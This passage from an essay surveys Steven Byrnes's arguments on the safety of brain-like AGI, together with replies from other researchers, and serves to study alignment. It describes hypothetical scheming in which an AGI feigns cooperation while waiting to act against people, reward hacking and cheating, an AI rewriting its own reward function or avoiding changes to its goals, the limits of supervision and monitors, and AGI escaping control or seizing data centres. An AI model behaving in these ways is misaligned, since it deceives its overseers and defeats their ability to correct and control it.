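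Byrnes thinks approval works differently in people. People first feel the reward when someone they are paying attention to is also paying attention to them and seems pleased. It then spreads to situations where they only imagine what a friend would think. Because the reward depends partly on their own thoughts, undetected cheating can still feel bad, and people come to take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. He attributes this to a small circuit in the hypothalamus, but that is still a hypothesis. He guesses that the genome's instructions for compassion and following norms amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what they are.

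Copying the circuit might not be enough. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines a superintelligence that wants admiration and gets it by brainwashing people. A separate reward for other people's happiness could also go wrong, for example if the system strapped everyone to tables and gave them heroin.

Byrnes also presents an argument between an optimist and a pessimist about whether a system too powerful to fear getting caught would stay honest. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes himself is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. The optimist replies that some people try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they cannot manipulate. These examples show that people can hold themselves to a standard without a real audience, but nearly all of them first learned their standards among people who could catch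 them.

### What imitation gives a language model

An LLM gets much of its behaviour by imitation, because it learns to write what it has seen people write. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that brains don't turn observation directly into action like this. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. In the same way, a brain-like AGI could watch people and learn all about kindness without becoming kind.

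Byrnes thinks LLMs have mostly seemed trustworthy mainly because they imitate human writing. In that writing, friendly behaviour is seldom the first stage of a ruthless plot, so a model that imitates friendly people will usually stay friendly. Unless some new safety technique prevents it, he expects a brain-like AGI to scheme, which means pretending to cooperate while waiting for a chance to act against people.

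He attributes about 99 per cent of an LLM's competence to imitation and gives some partly invented figures for a difficult proof:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After training on feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30% |

Learning to predict text multiplies the chance of success by 10⁴⁷, or about 156 doublings, and the later stages multiply it by another 300, or about eight doublings. Counted in doublings, text prediction supplies 95 per cent of the improvement. But the later stages still matter a great deal to anyone who relies on the model, because without them it would fail 999 times out of 1,000.

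Today's LLM agents fit the contrast less well than earlier chatbots did, because more of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. Byrnes had warned that such training rewards success by any means, including cheating, so it could weaken the good behaviour that comes from imitation. He thinks developers can reduce this effect but doesn't know if they can eliminate it. He also expects that any LLM that reached AGI would rely much more on rewards and keep learning during use, so he doesn't regard LLMs as a safe alternative.

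The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that many safety methods should work for both kinds of system. His examples were training on human feedback, interpretability (working out what a network's internal activity represents) and control, which aims to prevent harm even if an AI is untrustworthy. He also expects developers to move gradually from one kind to the other, perhaps by using an LLM as a component.

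Byrnes gives a good reason to doubt that human feedback would work as well on a brain-like AGI as it does on LLMs. In an LLM, feedback only adjusts behaviour already learned by imitation, and developers deliberately keep the adjustment small because pushing too hard leads the model to produce nonsense that scores well. A brain-like AGI would have to learn all its behaviour from rewards, so small adjustments wouldn't be enough, and a powerful planner might find loopholes more dangerous than nonsense. His argument is weaker against control measures. For example, a monitor can block unauthorised payments regardless of how the agent learned to make them.

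Byrnes gives two reasons not to be completely pessimistic. Evolution could shape human behaviour only through inborn drives found by trial and error, whereas programmers will be able to write an AGI's drives directly. He also thinks an AGI could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves, like a person who wants to be a good friend.

### Learning after the test

A brain-like AGI would keep changing its weights as it worked, whereas developers can release an LLM with the same weights they tested. Byrnes argued in 2025 that open-ended progress requires a system to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. He thought deployed LLMs couldn't yet do this in a lasting way.

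A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is less reassuring if the system can keep learning. Suppose two systems both score 20 per cent on a test of computer hacking. One has fixed weights, and the other halves its errors with every 100 hours of practice. After 300 hours, the second system's error rate will have fallen from 80 to 10 per cent, so it will score 90 per cent. If it can practise in a simulation at 80 times human speed, those 300 hours of practice will take less than four hours.

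A low score on the first day would therefore be poor evidence that the second system was safe to release. Testers would need to measure how quickly it improved with the tools and time it would have after release, and repeat the test as it learned. They would also need to recheck its motives, because new ideas could lead it to new goals.

Learning during use has one safety advantage. When the system tries something new, the reward function can correct its critic immediately, so ordinary mistakes needn't last. Byrnes names two exceptions. The system may take an action that can't be undone, such as rewriting the reward function, or it may avoid experiences that would change its goals, as people avoid an addictive drug.

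He doubts that a weaker, trusted AI could supervise such a system. Suppose an AGI has spent six months building a company. A supervisor that checks one decision in a thousand would lack the knowledge behind that decision, and acquiring it might mean repeating most of the project. The supervisor's own motives could also shift as it learned. Its lack of knowledge is a serious problem for judging strategy but less so for catching theft, since human auditors can find missing money without knowing how to run the company.

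A single test score is already harder to interpret for LLM agents, because it can depend on what the agent is allowed to keep as it works. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning than when it could keep only its own notes. Agents that save notes can also carry lessons from one task to another without changing their weights. People can at least read or delete the notes, which is much harder with knowledge spread through billions of weights.

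### Hawkins, George and Richards

Jeff Hawkins also divides the brain into a part that learns and older parts that supply drives, but he concludes that the danger is small. In the passages of his book *A Thousand Brains* that Byrnes quotes and paraphrases, he argues that the cortex learns a model of the world but, like a map, has no goals of its own and does nothing by itself. He attributes greed and the urge to survive to the older parts, which he says engineers need not copy.

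Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. He argues that useful machines will need a steering system too, and that their safety depends on how people design it. He also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins describes the cortex as hoping for a better future that the old brain could ruin, but a cortex without goals couldn't hope for anything.

The reply is convincing for AI that acts on its own. Hawkins's argument is still somewhat persuasive for a more limited product, such as a world-model that only answers questions. But companies already sell agents that carry out long tasks, and there is little reason to think they would stop selling them when a better learning algorithm became available.

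Dileep George told the podcaster Daniel Faggella that he wants AI to serve people, not make them obsolete. He expects AI to develop gradually enough for society to notice problems and adapt. Byrnes answered in 2024 that almost nobody pays attention to a new algorithm while it performs worse than existing AI, and that by the time it causes obvious trouble, it might be a couple of years or less from escaping human control. Competition could also make it hard to keep AI as a tool, because an owner who let thousands of AI-run businesses make their own decisions would expand faster than a rival who checked each decision.

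George's hope is more reasonable if the first cortical systems need large computers and work alongside LLMs, because people would then have some years of experience with weaker versions. His hope is much less reasonable if the first impressive version is nearly superintelligent, as Byrnes expects.

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, doubts that one system could do everything people want. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm can beat all others on every possible task. He accepts that the theorem covers many bizarre tasks that nobody cares about, and that the existence of humans proves human-level generality is possible. But he still expects that any system will have to specialise.

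Byrnes replies that a general system doesn't need to be good at everything from the start. If it can't predict the shape of a protein, it can download a program that can, or study the subject and write one. LLM agents already do some of this when they write and run a program for a calculation they would do badly themselves, which makes Richards's objection weaker than it once looked.

Richards also worries far more about people misusing AI than about AI turning against them. Byrnes agrees that misuse is a serious problem but says it doesn't make accidents less likely or justify ignoring them. Byrnes's forecast that training will be cheap strengthens Richards's concern, because anyone who could train a brain-like AGI could also choose its drives.

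### Using the brain to make AI safer

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault and colleagues treat the brain as a source of safety methods. They point out that people are the only known agents with general intelligence. People usually cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore without destroying themselves, understand what others mean and cooperate. The roadmap evaluates several ways to transfer these qualities to AI:

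- copying the brain's representations and architecture
- building robust senses and movement by imitating brain recordings and bodies
- training existing AI further on brain data
- using neuroscience methods to understand what happens inside AI
- building larger systems based on theories of human thought

These proposals differ in how well they answer Byrnes's concern. Training on brain data could restore some of the protection that imitation gives LLMs, if the recordings reflected people's motives as well as their perception. Methods for interpreting neurons, like those Benjamin Cowley's group used on macaque visual cortex, might help with any network.

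Copying the cortex's architecture could make vision more robust, but it wouldn't give an AI sympathy. Larger systems based on human thought could even mean we face the unsolved problem sooner. Byrnes would put more effort into studying the hypothalamus and brainstem, particularly the circuits behind compassion and following norms. If he is right about where motives come from, neuroscientists can help most with safety by studying parts of the brain that people building cortical AI mostly ignore.

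### Readable rules and unlabelled concepts

A graphical model might seem easier to inspect than a deep network. In the model that read a smudged CAT, every variable had a name and every link stated a probability, so anyone could trace why it preferred A to O. But a designer had supplied the names. If a system learned its own variables, an inspector might find only this:

P(variable 7,902 is on | variable 48,213 is on) = 0.83

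The number is exact, but the inspector doesn't know whether variable 48,213 represents a promise, a threat or the shadow under a chair.

The learning rule could still be easy to read. George's models learn largely by counting, and O'Reilly's rule fits on one line. Someone who understood the rule would know how the system forms concepts but not which concepts it had formed. If it had 10 million concepts and a person labeled one a minute for 2,000 hours a year, labeling them all would take 83 years, and the system would keep adding more. Byrnes compares the task to judging how well a chess champion is playing from a list of the connections in his brain. His *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026) expands his criticism of interpretability.

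Other AI systems could label concepts much faster, though people would have to trust the labels, and some concepts might have no human name. Because the critic is separate from the world-model, inspectors could start by looking for plans that the critic rates suspiciously highly, before they understood every concept involved. They could also train a detector for planned deception, but they would need reliable examples, and the detector might stop working as the system's concepts changed.

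Built-in structure is easier to read. A person could display Monty's model of a mug on a screen, but nobody has a comparable way to display a concept such as loyalty. If Mumford is right, such a concept might not have a variable of its own. If Cammarata is right, LLMs may be less opaque than they seem. So a graphical model's representations of shapes and objects may be easier to inspect than an LLM's, but its motives may be no easier.

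### Small training runs and large data centres

Many proposals for controlling AI focus on large data centres, because only a few companies can afford to train the leading LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that even knowing where every giant data centre was and what code it was running would do little to help governments control brain-like AGI. If a single gaming graphics card were enough for training, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence once they knew the method. In *Notes on technical alignment*, he guesses that other groups would match the first success within two years, and perhaps within months.

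Whether he is right depends heavily on how much computation such a system needs. Suppose a law covered every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

| System | Training computation | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for an efficient version | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 500 times below |
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 times below |
| A first version 5,000 times less efficient than Byrnes's guess | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 times above |

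Nobody has tested his estimate, because nobody has built such a system. If the first version is inefficient, a limit on large training runs would cover it and might give governments time to prepare. The limit would become less useful as researchers made the method more efficient.

Data centres would also matter after training. A single gaming card might run one AGI, but an AGI trying to gain power would benefit from running many copies of itself. Byrnes expects that by the time the first AGI exists, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. Protecting data centres from takeover could therefore be worthwhile even if anyone could train an AGI at home.

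Byrnes also fears that campaigns against LLMs will help the research he considers most dangerous. People developing alternatives often describe their work as more controllable, robust or interpretable, so they can present themselves as allies of the campaigners. He thinks most of these developers are sincere but mistaken. He thinks the path to brain-like AGI is through small experiments that researchers publish openly, and that governments are so unlikely to restrict these that the idea is hardly worth discussing.

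### Whether to publish cortical research

Researchers would then have to decide for themselves what to publish. Byrnes wants them to work out how to give an AGI good motives before they discover how the cortex learns. He hopes attempts to decode the cortex keep failing until researchers have a much better plan for safety. He once told a commenter that he didn't plan to post some ideas he had about the details of the cortical algorithm, though he thought his contribution would be tiny compared with full-time researchers' work. He has also urged George to work on motives first.

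George and O'Reilly have continued to publish detailed theories. Publishing lets other laboratories test the predictions and find mistakes. Safety researchers also need some idea of the design they are trying to make safe, and secrecy could leave that knowledge with only the company that made the discovery. Byrnes answers that the general design is already clear enough for people to start work on the reward function, and that further details of the cortex would add little.

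Byrnes is probably right that those details won't solve the problem of motives. But holding back another untested theory would also achieve little, because dozens already exist and none has produced a system that learns like a person. The case for caution would be much stronger if a program learned a wide range of skills from far less experience than existing AI needs. Its inventors could then publish the results and let outside safety researchers examine the code before deciding whether to release it. If Byrnes is right about how quickly superintelligence would follow, they would have very little time to do this.
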